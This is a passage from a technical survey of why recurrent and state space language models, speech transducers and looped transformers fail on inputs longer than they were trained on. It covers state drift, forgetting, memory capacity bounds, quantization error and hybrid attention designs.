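Another experiment left the weights unchanged. A model trained on Librispeech, a collection of read audiobooks, had an error of 3.2% on similar recordings and 99.8% on YouTube videos, where it output almost nothing. Chiu and colleagues cut the videos into 16-second segments that overlapped by two seconds, ran the model on each segment separately and merged the results. The error fell to 33.0%, and the share of missing words fell from 99.5% to 3.6%. The model could evidently recognise much of this speech when it processed no more than 16 seconds at a time. In most of the remaining errors, it mistook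 a word for one that sounds similar. The method did not help the voice-search model, which was less precise about when each word occurred.

Transducers do not always fail this badly. *A comparison of end-to-end models for long-form speech recognition* (2019) reports that a transducer trained on short utterances generalised to much longer ones, while attention-based models generally did not. The training data may explain part of the difference. The model that Chiu and colleagues trained on YouTube clips had an error of 22.3% on YouTube videos of up to 30 minutes, which is poor but far from complete failure. *Input Length Matters* (2021) found that longer training examples improved recognition of long recordings of telephone conversations.

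### Drift in recurrent language models

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, studied the same failure in language models, including Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and gated linear attention. An average over a whole text can hide a failure that starts late, so they measured prediction error separately at each position:

$$\text{perplexity}(t) = \exp\big(\mathbb{E}[-\log q(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1})]\big)$$

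Here $q$ is the probability the model gives the actual next token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many texts. By their definition, a model generalises to a longer length if its perplexity never rises above its lowest value within the training length. This is a reasonable standard for text, because later tokens have more context and should be no harder to predict.

Models trained on short sequences failed this test, and larger models needed longer training sequences to pass it. Training on more text also made models worse at handling longer inputs. A Mamba-2 model with 85 million parameters, trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, failed on longer ones only after it had trained on more than 7.5 times the amount of text recommended by the Chinchilla scaling laws, a standard rule for matching the amount of training data to the size of a model. The speech encoders had also handled long recordings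 better early in training than late.

In a published Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters and a training length of 2,048, the standard deviation of the hidden state's entries was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048. A few heads (the parallel parts of a layer) caused most of the change, and most of the others stayed stable.

To see how the early part of a text affects later predictions, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compared the model's prediction after a full text with its prediction after only the recent part:

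$$\text{EffRem}_T(t) = d\big(q(\cdot \mid x_{0:T}),\; q(\cdot \mid x_{t:T})\big)$$

Effective remembrance is the distance $d$ between a model's next-token probabilities given the full text and those given the text without its first $t$ tokens. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, so it runs from 0 to 1. If the full text gives "rain" a probability of 0.7 and "snow" 0.3, and the recent part gives 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1. For ordinary text it should be close to 0 when $t$ is small, because words from thousands of positions ago rarely affect the next one. But in a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters, deleting the opening of an 8,192-token text changed the prediction at the end considerably.

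The second prediction also comes from a run that starts with a state of zeros at position $t$, so a high value can mean either that the model is using the early tokens or that a state updated over 8,000 steps no longer works like a fresh one. The second explanation is more likely, since these models also predict badly at such positions.

These results led to the unexplored-states hypothesis. A model's attainable states are all those it would reach when run on real sequences of any length, and training on short sequences covers only some of them. The hypothesis is that, with enough training, the model fits the covered states so closely that it does badly on the rest. This accounts for both findings, since shorter sequences cover fewer states and longer training makes the model fit them more closely.

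### Four ways to choose the starting state

If the hypothesis is right, a model should not need long training sequences. It should be enough to start short ones from the kinds of states that long sequences produce. In a linear recurrent model, a starting state $h_{-1}$ just adds one term to the state at step $t$:

$$h_t = \sum_{s=0}^{t} A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1} B_s x_s \;+\; A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_0\, h_{-1}$$

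Buitrago Ruiz and Gu took published Mamba-2 models of three sizes, trained them for 100 more steps with each of four kinds of starting state, and tested them on texts of up to 32,000 tokens:

| Starting state during training | 370 million | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise with a fixed spread | Slightly better | Fails | Fails |
| Noise fitted to the final states of each head | Much better | Much better | Fails |
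| Final state of a different text (state passing) | Works | Works | Works |
| Final state of the previous chunk of the same text | Works | Works | Works |

The methods worked better when their starting states were closer to ones a model can actually reach. Fitted noise has the right mean and variance for each head but treats the entries as independent, and the researchers suspect that entries depend more strongly on each other in the states of larger models. The last method, truncated backpropagation through time, processes long texts in order, chunk by chunk. State passing did about as well with shuffled texts, so a model does not seem to need long texts as such. In state passing, one training sequence in ten still started from a state of all zeros, to keep the model accurate at the beginning of a text.

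After retraining with state passing, the 130-million-parameter model's state had a larger spread than the original's at almost every position, but the spread stayed about the same after position 2,048. State passing therefore worked without keeping the state small, and an unusually large state is harmless if the model has trained on states of that size.

Mamba-2 models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens kept their perplexity stable up to 128,000 tokens after 500 extra training steps, about 0.1% of the original training. Mamba-1 needed 1,000 steps. The extra training added no weights and used sequences no longer than the original ones.

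As with convolution kernels that fade with distance, a model could keep perplexity stable without using the whole text, for example by ignoring everything except the last 2,048 tokens. State passing also made predictions depend less on distant tokens. This is desirable if their influence was spurious, but a model with a shorter memory would give the same result.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu therefore added tasks that cannot be solved from recent text alone. State passing improved results on BABILong, a set of questions about facts scattered through long texts, at lengths of up to 256,000 tokens. In passkey retrieval, where the model must find a five-digit number hidden in filler text, a 780-million-parameter model trained with fitted noise on 2,048-token texts had perfect accuracy at 256,000 tokens. They used fitted noise for this task because the final state of a training text already contains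 a passkey, which makes it a poor starting state for the next text.

The gains were smaller on copying, where every token matters. Small Mamba-2 models trained from scratch to copy sequences of 50 to 100 tokens were tested on sequences of 300. The standard model got 27% of the characters right, and the model trained with state passing got 47%. More than half of the output was still wrong even with familiar states, perhaps because a state of fixed size also had to hold at least three times as much as in training.

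### A state that never learned to forget

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, put the failure down to a state that is too large for the training length. Each head of Mamba-2 stores and retrieves information by the rules

$$h_t = \alpha_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

where the current input sets $\alpha_t$ (between 0 and 1), $B_t$ and $C_t$. The state is a sum of everything stored so far, with older items scaled down by the $\alpha$ values since they arrived. To retrieve item $s$, the model makes $C_t$ match $B_s$. If all the other $B$ vectors are at right angles to $B_s$, the other items contribute nothing and the model gets back a scaled copy of $x_s$. Only a limited number of vectors can be at right angles to each other, though, so on a long text the other items start to interfere. The remedy is to forget, by making $\alpha_t$ small enough to clear out old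 items.

Their tests suggest that Mamba-2 had not learned to do this. All the published models except the smallest found passkeys almost perfectly in texts of up to 8,000 tokens. Beyond 16,000 tokens, their accuracy was poor or zero, even when the passkey was close to the end. Old material ruined the recall of recent material, whereas a model with a limited memory should lose old items and keep recent ones. In one layer of the 370-million-parameter model, three of the first eight heads kept more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 steps.

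Chen and colleagues then forced the model to forget, with no further training. One method multiplied every $\alpha_t$ by 0.9999 and every $B_t$ by 0.75. The first factor looks negligible, but over 8,192 steps it cuts an old item to 44% of what would have remained, and over 32,768 steps to 4%. Prediction on long texts improved, at some cost on short ones. Another method used the fact that the state is a sum. Let $\bar\alpha$ be the product of the last $r$ values of $\alpha$. Then

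$$h_t - \bar\alpha\, h_{t-r}$$

contains only what the last $r$ tokens stored. The subtraction removes everything older, and it too improved prediction on long texts.

Their explanation is that a large state can hold nearly everything in a short training text, so the model can predict well without learning to forget. They trained a 370-million-parameter model from scratch on sequences of 512 tokens. As training continued, its passkey retrieval got better within 512 tokens and worse beyond. They also found that models learned to forget only if their training length was above a threshold, which grew in proportion to the size of the state. A larger state therefore requires longer training sequences. With further training, a 370-million-parameter model retrieved passkeys almost perfectly from 256,000 tokens.

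This account and the unexplored-states hypothesis both predict that longer training sequences help, that more training at the same length hurts, and that models with larger states fail sooner. The success of state passing is also consistent with both, since a model that starts with a full state has to learn to make room in it. Chen and colleagues found that the mean and variance of some heads changed sharply beyond the training length even when the input consisted only of line breaks. This fits the unexplored-states hypothesis slightly better, because such an input contains almost nothing to remember, so the state can drift without an overload of information.

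### Skipping tokens

Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2024), in *DeciMamba*, came to nearly the opposite diagnosis for the original Mamba, which is that early information fades too fast. In their notation, the influence of item $j$ on the last step $L$ contains the factor

$$\exp\Big(A \sum_{k=j+1}^{L} \Delta_k\Big)$$

where $A$ is negative and each $\Delta_k$ is a positive number that the model computes from its input. A large $\Delta_k$ makes the model store more of the current token and erase more of the old state. A value near 0 leaves the state almost unchanged.

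They trained a model with 130 million parameters to retrieve passkeys from texts of 2,000 tokens and ran it on texts of 16,000. In one of the layers that normally carry information over long distances, the first tokens no longer had any visible influence on the last outputs. In most layers the sum of the $\Delta_k$ grew in proportion to the length of the text, as expected, but in the two layers with the longest reach it grew exponentially. Extra terms alone would not cause exponential growth, so the typical $\Delta_k$ must have increased on longer texts. These gates were behaving differently than in training, which would make sense if they were receiving unfamiliar inputs from the layers below.

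DeciMamba keeps only the tokens with the largest $\Delta_k$ in these long-range layers and discards the rest before the recurrence runs. For example, if every token preserves 99.95% of the old state, 37% of an early item remains after 2,000 tokens, but only 0.03% remains after 16,000. Running the recurrence on just 2,000 of the 16,000 tokens would raise the remaining share to 37%. The actual benefit is smaller because the discarded tokens are the ones that erase least.

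Ben-Kish and colleagues report that this lets a trained Mamba handle texts much longer than those it was trained on, without retraining. The method relies on most of a long text being unimportant. It therefore suits passkey retrieval, where nearly all the text is filler, but would fail on parity, where the answer depends on every digit.

Both explanations may be right. They concern different versions of Mamba, one trained on general text and the other on passkeys, and a model can have some heads that keep too much information and some layers that lose too much. In both cases, the fix makes the state after a long text more like the state after a short one.

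### Contraction

A recurrent model can rule out drift if its step function always brings different states closer together. A step function $F$ is a contraction if there is a constant $c$ below 1 such that, for any two states and any input,

$$\|F(h, x) - F(h', x)\| \le c\,\|h - h'\|$$

If one copy of the model has already read a million items, another starts from a state of zeros, and both then read the same $n$ items, the distance between their states shrinks to at most $c^n$ times its initial value. An initial distance of 1 is below one millionth after 132 steps if $c = 0.9$, and after 1,375 steps if $c = 0.99$.

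The second copy is the model running on a short sequence, so every state the model can reach on a long input is within a millionth of a state it reaches on the last 132 items alone. If the training sequences are longer than 132 items and contain similar stretches of input, a longer input leads to no unfamiliar states. A convolutional network has the same guarantee because its outputs depend on a fixed window.

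The drawback is also the same, because inputs more than 132 steps old have almost no effect. Such a network cannot compute parity, for instance, because the effect of the first digit fades until no output layer of limited precision can detect it. The exact parity cell, which turns $h$ into $1 - h$ when it reads a 1, leaves the distance between two states unchanged, so its $c$ is exactly 1.

Contraction prevents drift only if it happens in few steps compared with the training length. The heads that kept 99.7% of the first token after 8,000 steps do contract, but at that rate a difference between two hidden states would take more than 35 million steps to shrink to a millionth of its original size.

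Some tasks require little memory of old inputs. Tang, Ildiz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks*, trained a Mamba-style model to predict the next output of an unknown physical system from its past outputs. They generated 10,000 random linear systems with noise, in which a disturbance eventually fades by about 5% per step. About 8% of it is left after 50 steps, so old observations add little to a prediction. They trained the model and a small transformer with the GPT-2 design on runs of 30 steps, then tested both on runs of 50. Beyond step 30, the transformer's error rose clearly, while the Mamba-style model's error stayed comparatively stable.

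The comparison may make the state space model look better than it is. GPT-2 normally uses a learned position table, and the rows for steps 31 to 50 would have been untrained. The test inputs were also less than twice as long as the training inputs.

Tang and colleagues prove that a disturbance $n$ steps in the past can change the model's expected loss by at most a constant times

$$n^5 \max(\alpha, \rho)^n$$

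where $\alpha < 1$ describes how fast the model forgets and $\rho < 1$ how fast the system does. They assume that the noise is bounded and that both the model and the system are stable. The exponential factor wins eventually, but not soon. For $\rho = 0.95$ the expression keeps growing until $n$ is about 97, so the bound cannot explain what happened within 50 steps. In another test, they switched the system to different dynamics halfway through. The state space model recovered faster than the transformer, as one would expect of a model that lets old observations fade.

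A weaker condition is that the hidden states settle into a stable range. Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026), in *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention*, designed a recurrent model called KronLSTM with this in mind. Its state is a matrix $S$ that links keys to values, and each step corrects the strength of a single link:

$$S_{t+1} = S_t - \beta\,(v_t^\top S_t k_t - c_t)\, v_t k_t^\top$$

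The number $v_t^\top S_t k_t$ measures how strongly the memory links key $k_t$ to value $v_t$, and the update moves it towards the target $c_t$. Each update shrinks the difference between two states along one direction and leaves it unchanged along all others, so a single step isn't a contraction. Averaged over varied inputs, however, the difference shrinks along every direction.

Hartl and colleagues prove that, for suitably small steps and a memory that starts at zero, the expected squared size of the state satisfies

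$$\mathbb{E}\,\|S_t\|^2 \le \frac{4\,\mathbb{E}[c^2]}{\lambda_{\min}}$$

at every step. Here $\lambda_{\min}$ measures how often the inputs reach the direction they cover least. The distribution of states also converges to a fixed one. The proof assumes a constant $\beta$ and inputs that are drawn independently from the same distribution, which text is not.

Even under these assumptions, convergence can take more steps than a training sequence contains. In KronLSTM the keys and values have unit length, so $\lambda_{\min}$ is at most one divided by the number of entries in $S$. A 128 × 128 matrix has 16,384 entries, so in at least one direction the average state needs about 16,000 steps or more to cover 63% of the distance to its final value. The KronLSTM models were trained on sequences of about 8,000 tokens. The full model also has a forget gate, which speeds up convergence but shortens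 the memory. A bound on the size of the state therefore prevents numerical failure but does not ensure that the states on a long input are familiar.

### Looping the same layers in depth

Drift also occurs in looped transformers, which repeat the same block of layers through the depth of the network. They can use more computation on a longer problem without extra parameters. Each loop's output is the input to the next, much like a hidden state.

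Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, converted a pretrained language model with 24 layers and half a billion parameters into a looped one. The first eight layers run once, the middle eight run as a loop, and the last eight read out an answer. The main task was to track five items in five boxes through a series of moves. They made two changes to ordinary training. The target after loop $k$ was the correct answer after the first $k$ moves, and after every loop they rescaled the state $s_k$ of each token to the size it had after the first loop:

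$$s_k \leftarrow s_k \cdot \frac{\mathrm{rms}(s_1)}{\mathrm{rms}(s_k)}$$

where rms is the root mean square of the entries. The next table shows models trained on at most 16 moves. The reach is the number of moves at which accuracy first fell below halfway between guessing and perfect, as a multiple of 16. The longest test had 256 moves, and guessing gives 20%:

| Training target | Rescaled | Reach | Accuracy at 256 moves |
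|---|---|---|---|
| Answer after $k$ moves at loop $k$ | Yes | 16 or more in all three runs | 99–100% |
| Answer after $k$ moves at loop $k$ | No | 1.8 | 20% |
| Final answer at the last loop | Yes | 8 in the best of three runs | 19–36% |
| Final answer at the last loop | No | 1.5 | 15% |

Without rescaling, a model trained with the right target at every loop did no better than guessing on the longest inputs. Rescaling alone was not enough either, because a model trained only on final answers can use its loops in a way that doesn't extend to longer problems.

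In a harder version, where the model trained on up to 32 moves and had to place all five items correctly, accuracy at 512 moves averaged 95.5%. When the same language model was instead trained to write out every intermediate state, it was perfect at 32 moves but scored 0.8% at 512. However, the looped models had to stop at the right time. At 512 moves, a few extra loops reduced accuracy to almost zero, so Wang and colleagues trained the model to signal when it had finished. The method was also less reliable in larger models. With 7 billion parameters, mean accuracy at 256 moves was 80.7%, with a standard deviation of 33 points between runs.

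*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* describes looped transformers that had neither of these aids. They trained from scratch on 2 to 10 swaps of five coloured balls, with one loop per swap and only the final arrangement as a target. The best model got every ball right in 99.4% of sequences of 11 to 19 swaps and in 35.1% of sequences of 20 to 40. An ordinary transformer with 12 separate layers scored 38.1% and 0%.

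Running a smaller looped model for 25% more loops at test time raised its accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0% to 29.4%, but with three times as many loops accuracy was only 24.4%. On 40 to 80 swaps, accuracy never rose above 0.2%, however many loops the model ran.

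## What a hidden state of fixed size can hold

A recurrent model with the right step function can fail on a long input, even if all its states resemble those in training, because its state is too small to hold everything the task requires. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the memory in a model's parameters, which is the same for every input, from the memory that depends on the input. Adding parameters without enlarging the state does not make more room for the input.

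### Counting the histories a state can tell apart

A state of $b$ bits can take at most $2^b$ values. If two input sequences lead to the same value, the model produces the same outputs for any later input, so it can distinguish at most $2^b$ input sequences.

Suppose a model has to read $n$ random tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ and then reproduce them. There are $V^n$ possible strings and each needs its own state, so

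$$2^b \ge V^n, \qquad \text{or} \qquad b \ge n \log_2 V$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token takes 15.6 bits. A state with one million usable bits can therefore hold at most about 64,000 tokens. The simple recurrent layer with 128 state cells of 32 bits can hold at most 262 tokens.

Jelassi and colleagues prove that a model with a state of $b$ bits can copy at most a fraction $2^b / V^n$ of all strings of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the state has exactly enough room for $n$ of them, the model can copy at most 1 in 50,000 strings that are one token longer. The limit holds for any number of parameters and any amount of computation per step, so no training method can lift it. Ordinary text takes less room than arbitrary strings because it is partly predictable. If a model needed only 4 bits per token to record a text, a state of a million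 bits would hold 250,000 tokens.

Tasks differ greatly in how much memory they need as the input grows:

| Task | Bits needed | Length 1,000 | Length 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tracking five objects | $\log_2 120$ | 7 | 7 |
| Counting one symbol | $\log_2 (n+1)$ | 10 | 20 |
| Copying, vocabulary of 50,000 | $n \log_2 V$ | 15,610 | 15.6 million |

A fixed-size state is enough for the first two tasks at any input length. The memory needed for counting grows very slowly with length, while the memory needed for copying grows in proportion to it, so both eventually exceed what a fixed state can hold.

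The order of the input can decide which group a task belongs to. Jelassi and colleagues trained models to find a short key in a text and output the tokens that followed it, using strings of up to 30 tokens. When the key came after the text, the model had to store the whole text because the key could match any part of it. Mamba and the LSTM did poorly beyond the training length. When the key came first, they only had to store the key and detect it in the text. They then generalised perfectly to longer strings and outperformed transformers that used ALiBi or no position encoding.

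### Copying and lookup in trained models

The same team trained models to copy random strings of letters. The transformers and Mamba had about 160 million parameters, and the LSTM had about 40 million, the largest the team managed to train. On strings of up to 300 letters, Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers, and the LSTM did not learn the task.

They then trained on strings of up to 50 letters, until every model was perfect at those lengths, and tested on up to 1,000. A copy counted only if every letter was right. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters, while that of the transformers declined gradually. One transformer was almost perfect at 1,000 letters. Its position encoding restricts some attention heads to the last few tokens and lets others attend to everything.

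Mamba's state was large enough to hold the longer strings it failed to copy, but the model had not learned to use that capacity for them. A string of 1,000 random letters takes 4,700 bits, or 147 32-bit numbers, and the state of a Mamba model of this size holds far more than that. In later work, state passing improved results on a similar copying task but did not solve it.

The best transformer did not learn a perfect rule either. It matched the latest few letters to an earlier occurrence and output what had followed it. Its accuracy dropped when a string contained the same stretch of five or more letters twice.

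Jelassi and colleagues found the same gap in published language models trained on the same text, comparing Pythia transformers with Mamba models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest transformer was better than the largest Mamba at looking up a name in a phone book of at least 70 entries, even though the Mamba models were slightly better at predicting text. The transformers were also much better at copying passages. Shuffling the words, which makes a passage harder to compress, lowered copying accuracy for both designs, but more for Mamba. The largest Mamba copied none of the shuffled 300-token passages correctly.

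### Retrieval hidden inside other tasks

*RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) proves that writing out intermediate steps, which helps transformers on many problems, does not get recurrent models around the limit. Suppose a model reads $n$ tokens and is then asked for the token at position $i$. Someone who had only the model's state could restart the model from that state with $i = 1$, then $i = 2$, and so on, and recover the entire sequence, so the state must contain all of it. Any intermediate steps the model writes come from the state and the question, so they cannot restore information that the state has lost.

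Wen and colleagues show that the limit also affects problems that don't look like retrieval. One is deciding whether a graph, given as a list of edges, is a tree, meaning that exactly one path joins any two points. In their construction, many points are each linked to one of two hubs, and the last edge joins two neighbouring points, $k$ and $k+1$. If they belong to different hubs, the edge connects the two halves and the graph is a tree. If they share a hub, the edge closes a loop and leaves the halves separate, so the graph is not a tree. Since $k$ comes last, the model must store whether the hubs differ for every neighbouring pair, which takes about one bit per point.

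They trained Mamba models and transformers of 0.5 to 2 million parameters on such graphs with 16, 32 and 64 points. Neither design learned to answer directly, without writing out intermediate steps. When the models wrote out the steps, the transformers did consistently better, and Mamba's accuracy fell sharply as the graphs grew. A Mamba model with one attention layer on top did about as well as a transformer.

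Wen and colleagues separated the effect of retrieval from that of length using HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. They added up to six related but unnecessary paragraphs and compared a transformer of 1.3 billion parameters with two models distilled from it (trained to imitate it), a Mamba model and a hybrid. They used only questions that all three models could answer from the two necessary paragraphs. With the paragraphs in random order, Mamba lost the most accuracy as more were added, while the hybrid, which had only four attention layers, lost much less. When the two necessary paragraphs always came last, the accuracy of all three models stayed stable, although the texts were just as long.

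### How close trained models come to the ceiling

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured how much trained models hold. In the simplest linear attention layer, the state is a matrix that accumulates links between keys and values:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

The layer read random key-value pairs and then had to return the value for each key. With half of the 8,192 possible tokens serving as values, it recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. Accuracy fell smoothly as the number of pairs grew, because the stored pairs interfered more with each other.

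In the same experiment, Lindqvist and Orvieto varied the number of parameters from 0.27 million to 4.4 million while holding the size of the state fixed. The number of pairs recalled hardly changed in most configurations, but it grew in proportion to the size of the state when they enlarged it. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) derives a similar dependence on state size from theory, for a simplified linear version of Mamba.

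Choosing one of 4,096 values takes 12 bits, but the trained layers needed 32 numbers of 32 bits each, or 1,024 bits, for each pair. By this measure, they used little more than 1% of the available bits. With a vocabulary of about 32,000, they needed 36 numbers per pair. At that rate, a state of a million bits, or 31,250 numbers, would hold about 870 pairs, while the counting bound for random tokens is tens of thousands.

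Even this lower capacity is considerable. One layer with the state size used in their language models recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a context of 16,000 tokens after training on the task. Ordinary language training leaves much of this capacity unused. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a DeltaNet language model and a transformer, each with about 340 million parameters, on contexts of 4,096 tokens. They then gave each model a passage followed by the same passage again and measured how often it predicted the next token of the repeat correctly, with the correct earlier tokens supplied:

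| Model | Passage length | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2,048 | 95.4% |
| DeltaNet | 2,048 | 56% |
| DeltaNet | 4,096 | about 50%, the same as without the first copy |
| DeltaNet trained further on copying | 4,096 | 99.8% |
| The same model | 16,384 | 62% |

The further training used passages of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. A transformer with the same extra training copied perfectly up to 4,096 tokens but fell to 3% at 8,192, so a growing cache does not guarantee accuracy on longer inputs either. More training on passages of up to 16,384 tokens raised DeltaNet's accuracy to 98% at that length and 77% at 32,768. However, the first round of copying training lowered DeltaNet's accuracy on text without an earlier copy from 49.4% to 22.4%.

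Part of the explanation is that recall rarely helps a model predict ordinary text. Only about 1.7% of the tokens in the test text completed a rare word pair that had already appeared in the same context. Two changes to training, repeating some sentences within texts and giving more weight to tokens that benefit from distant context, raised accuracy on extracting facts from documents by 18.5 percentage points, averaged over four recurrent designs. They also made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

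How much a model can recall from a fixed-size state also depends on how it forgets. When trained to copy 4,096 random tokens, linear attention without decay got 91.4% right. Kimi Delta Attention, which can fade each channel of its state separately, got 48.5% with a state of the same size. Many of its channels still lost their content after training. Forgetting keeps the state from overloading on long texts, but here it erased information the model still needed.

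### Rounding errors that return to the state

To save memory, developers often store the state at reduced precision, for example 4 bits per number. *When Dynamic Scaling Fails* (2026) points out that this is riskier for a recurrent state than for an attention cache. The rounding error in a state carries forward because each state is an input to the next step, whereas the error in a cached key stays the same after the key is stored.

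Suppose each step keeps a fraction $a$ of a cell's content, and the computer then rounds the cell to the nearest multiple of $\delta$. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the new rounding error at step $t$, the total error is

$$E_t = a E_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Each $\varepsilon_t$ is at most $\delta/2$ in size. If they all have the same sign, the total can approach $\frac{\delta/2}{1-a}$, which is $50\delta$ for $a = 0.99$ and $500\delta$ for $a = 0.999$. The cells that hold information longest therefore accumulate the most error, as *ReplaySSM* (2026) also finds in its analysis of whole state matrices.

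Rounding errors with the same sign are a realistic concern. When each update is small compared with the state, rounding discards part of the update at every step, and *LeapQuant* (2026) reports that the resulting errors add up instead of cancelling. In the extreme case, rounding discards the whole update and the state stops changing. For example, if a cell holds 0.5, each token adds 0.02, and the computer rounds to the nearest 0.1, then 0.52 is rounded back to 0.5 at every step.

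One remedy is to keep the remainder and add it back before the next rounding. In the example, the remainder grows to 0.02 and then 0.04, and at the third token the sum is 0.56, which rounds to 0.6. According to *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026), storing the remainders takes 16 bits per number while the model generates text, so a 4-bit state needs 20 bits per number in total.

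Another remedy is to round up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average error zero. For $a = 0.999$, the typical error stays below about $11\delta$. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) proves that with unbiased rounding, errors from different steps do not reinforce each other on average, whereas with ordinary rounding they can do so indefinitely. ReplaySSM avoids the build-up by running the recurrence on a high-precision copy of the state and using the rounded copy only to compute outputs. LeapQuant rounds once per group of tokens instead of once per token.

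Rounding does no harm to a rule such as parity, whose state only has to hold 0 or 1.

### Adding attention back

The most common response to the memory limit is a hybrid model, which combines recurrent layers with some attention layers. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes two hybrids that use Gated DeltaNet for their recurrent layers, Olmo Hybrid and Qwen3-Next. Olmo Hybrid has 7 billion parameters, and Gated DeltaNet replaces most of its attention layers. Kimi Linear, another hybrid, uses a refinement of Gated DeltaNet called Kimi Delta Attention.

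Wen and colleagues prove that a linear recurrent network with a single attention layer on top can, in principle, solve any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, provided it writes out intermediate steps. However, the attention layer brings back a cache that grows with the input. A 32-layer transformer with keys and values of 128 numbers each stores 8,192 numbers per token. Keeping attention in only every fourth layer reduces this to 2,048, which is still about two billion numbers after a million tokens.

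More memory does not ensure that the hybrid generalises to longer inputs. Phan, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids*, trained models on lists of up to 25 key–value pairs and tested them on up to 100. One task was to give the sum of all the values modulo 10, which requires the model to track a running total. The other was to recall the value for a given key. The table shows accuracy for models trained on one task at a time. Guessing the sum gives 0.10:

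| Model | Sum, 25 pairs | Sum, 30 | Sum, 35 | Sum, 100 | Recall, 25 | Recall, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Transformer | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Attention on top of an LSTM | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| LSTM and attention side by side | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Adding attention improved recall but made the running total inaccurate on longer inputs. The LSTM inside the hybrid could have computed the sum exactly, as it does alone, and the attention layers could have passed the result on. Instead, the hybrid learned a shortcut through attention that worked only up to about the training length.

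Phan and colleagues therefore trained the LSTM alone first, with the attention layers switched off, and then trained everything together. On the combined task, where a model had to give both the sum and the recalled value, hybrids trained this way stayed above 90% accuracy at three times the training length. Accuracy dropped at 100 pairs, and Phan and colleagues attribute this to attention spreading its weight over more items.

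The damage is not inevitable, since the hybrids in Ai2's StateBench experiments came close to the purely recurrent model on all but the hardest level. Hybrids often do well on retrieval. *Retrievit* (2026) trained models to find short sequences in texts of up to 100 tokens, and its hybrids were nearly perfect on longer texts until these reached ten times the training length. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Hierarchical Sparse Attention Models* (2025) reports that RAMba, which combines a state space model with sparse attention, generalised to 64 times its training length on RULER, a set of tests that mostly involve finding planted facts.

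### A window of recent tokens

Attention also uses a fixed amount of memory if it keeps only the keys and values of the latest $w$ tokens. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) treats such a window as a recurrent state of $2wd$ numbers, where $d$ is the length of each key and value. With $d = 128$, a window of 64 tokens stores 16,384 numbers, the same as a 128 × 128 linear attention matrix. At the rate Lindqvist and Orvieto measured, such a matrix could hold about 500 associations from anywhere in the text, so one might expect it to outperform the window easily.

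Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, found the opposite for transformers that developers had converted to linear attention. Conversion replaces the attention in a trained model and then trains it further, usually on far less text than the original training used. The alternative needed no training at all. They limited each token's attention to the most recent tokens and the first four of the text, which transformers use as a place to put unneeded attention. The table compares the two approaches for one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a window of 512 tokens and its strongest converted version, QRWKV7. Scores are percentages:

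| Test | Full attention | Window | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 75.6 | 41.7 | 29.6 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 64.0 | 39.6 | 45.1 |
| Long documents (LongBench) | 36.5 | 17.2 | 10.5 |
| RULER | 98.6 | 22.7 | 10.9 |
| BABILong, 16,000 tokens | 61.0 | 44.2 | 45.2 |

The window averaged higher than the converted model on both the generation and long-context tests, for this model and the four others tested, though the converted model scored higher on some individual tests. Scores depended heavily on window size, and a 64-token window scored zero on arithmetic problems.

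Both approaches remain far behind full attention when the answer depends on distant text. A 512-token window directly covers only an eighth of a 4,096-token text, although information can travel further through successive layers. On one test that hides a single fact in a text of this length, the window scored 23.0%, the two converted models 5.8% and 0%, and full attention 99.8%. The comparison left out hybrids with full-attention layers and recurrent models trained from scratch. It provides stronger evidence that brief conversion fails to teach a model to use its state than that a window is the better form of memory.

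### Larger states and external storage

Some designs keep the recurrent form but enlarge the state. Updating a larger state normally takes more computation at every step, but *Sparse Delta Memory* (2026) avoids this by using only a few of many memory slots at a time. To score a million slots, it computes two lists of 1,000 scores, and each slot's score is the sum of one entry from each list. *Multi-State Linear Attention with Generalized Second-Order Routing* (2026) surveys other methods, which divide the text into segments and give each segment its own state. If the number of states is capped, the counting bound still applies to their combined size; otherwise, memory grows with the input.

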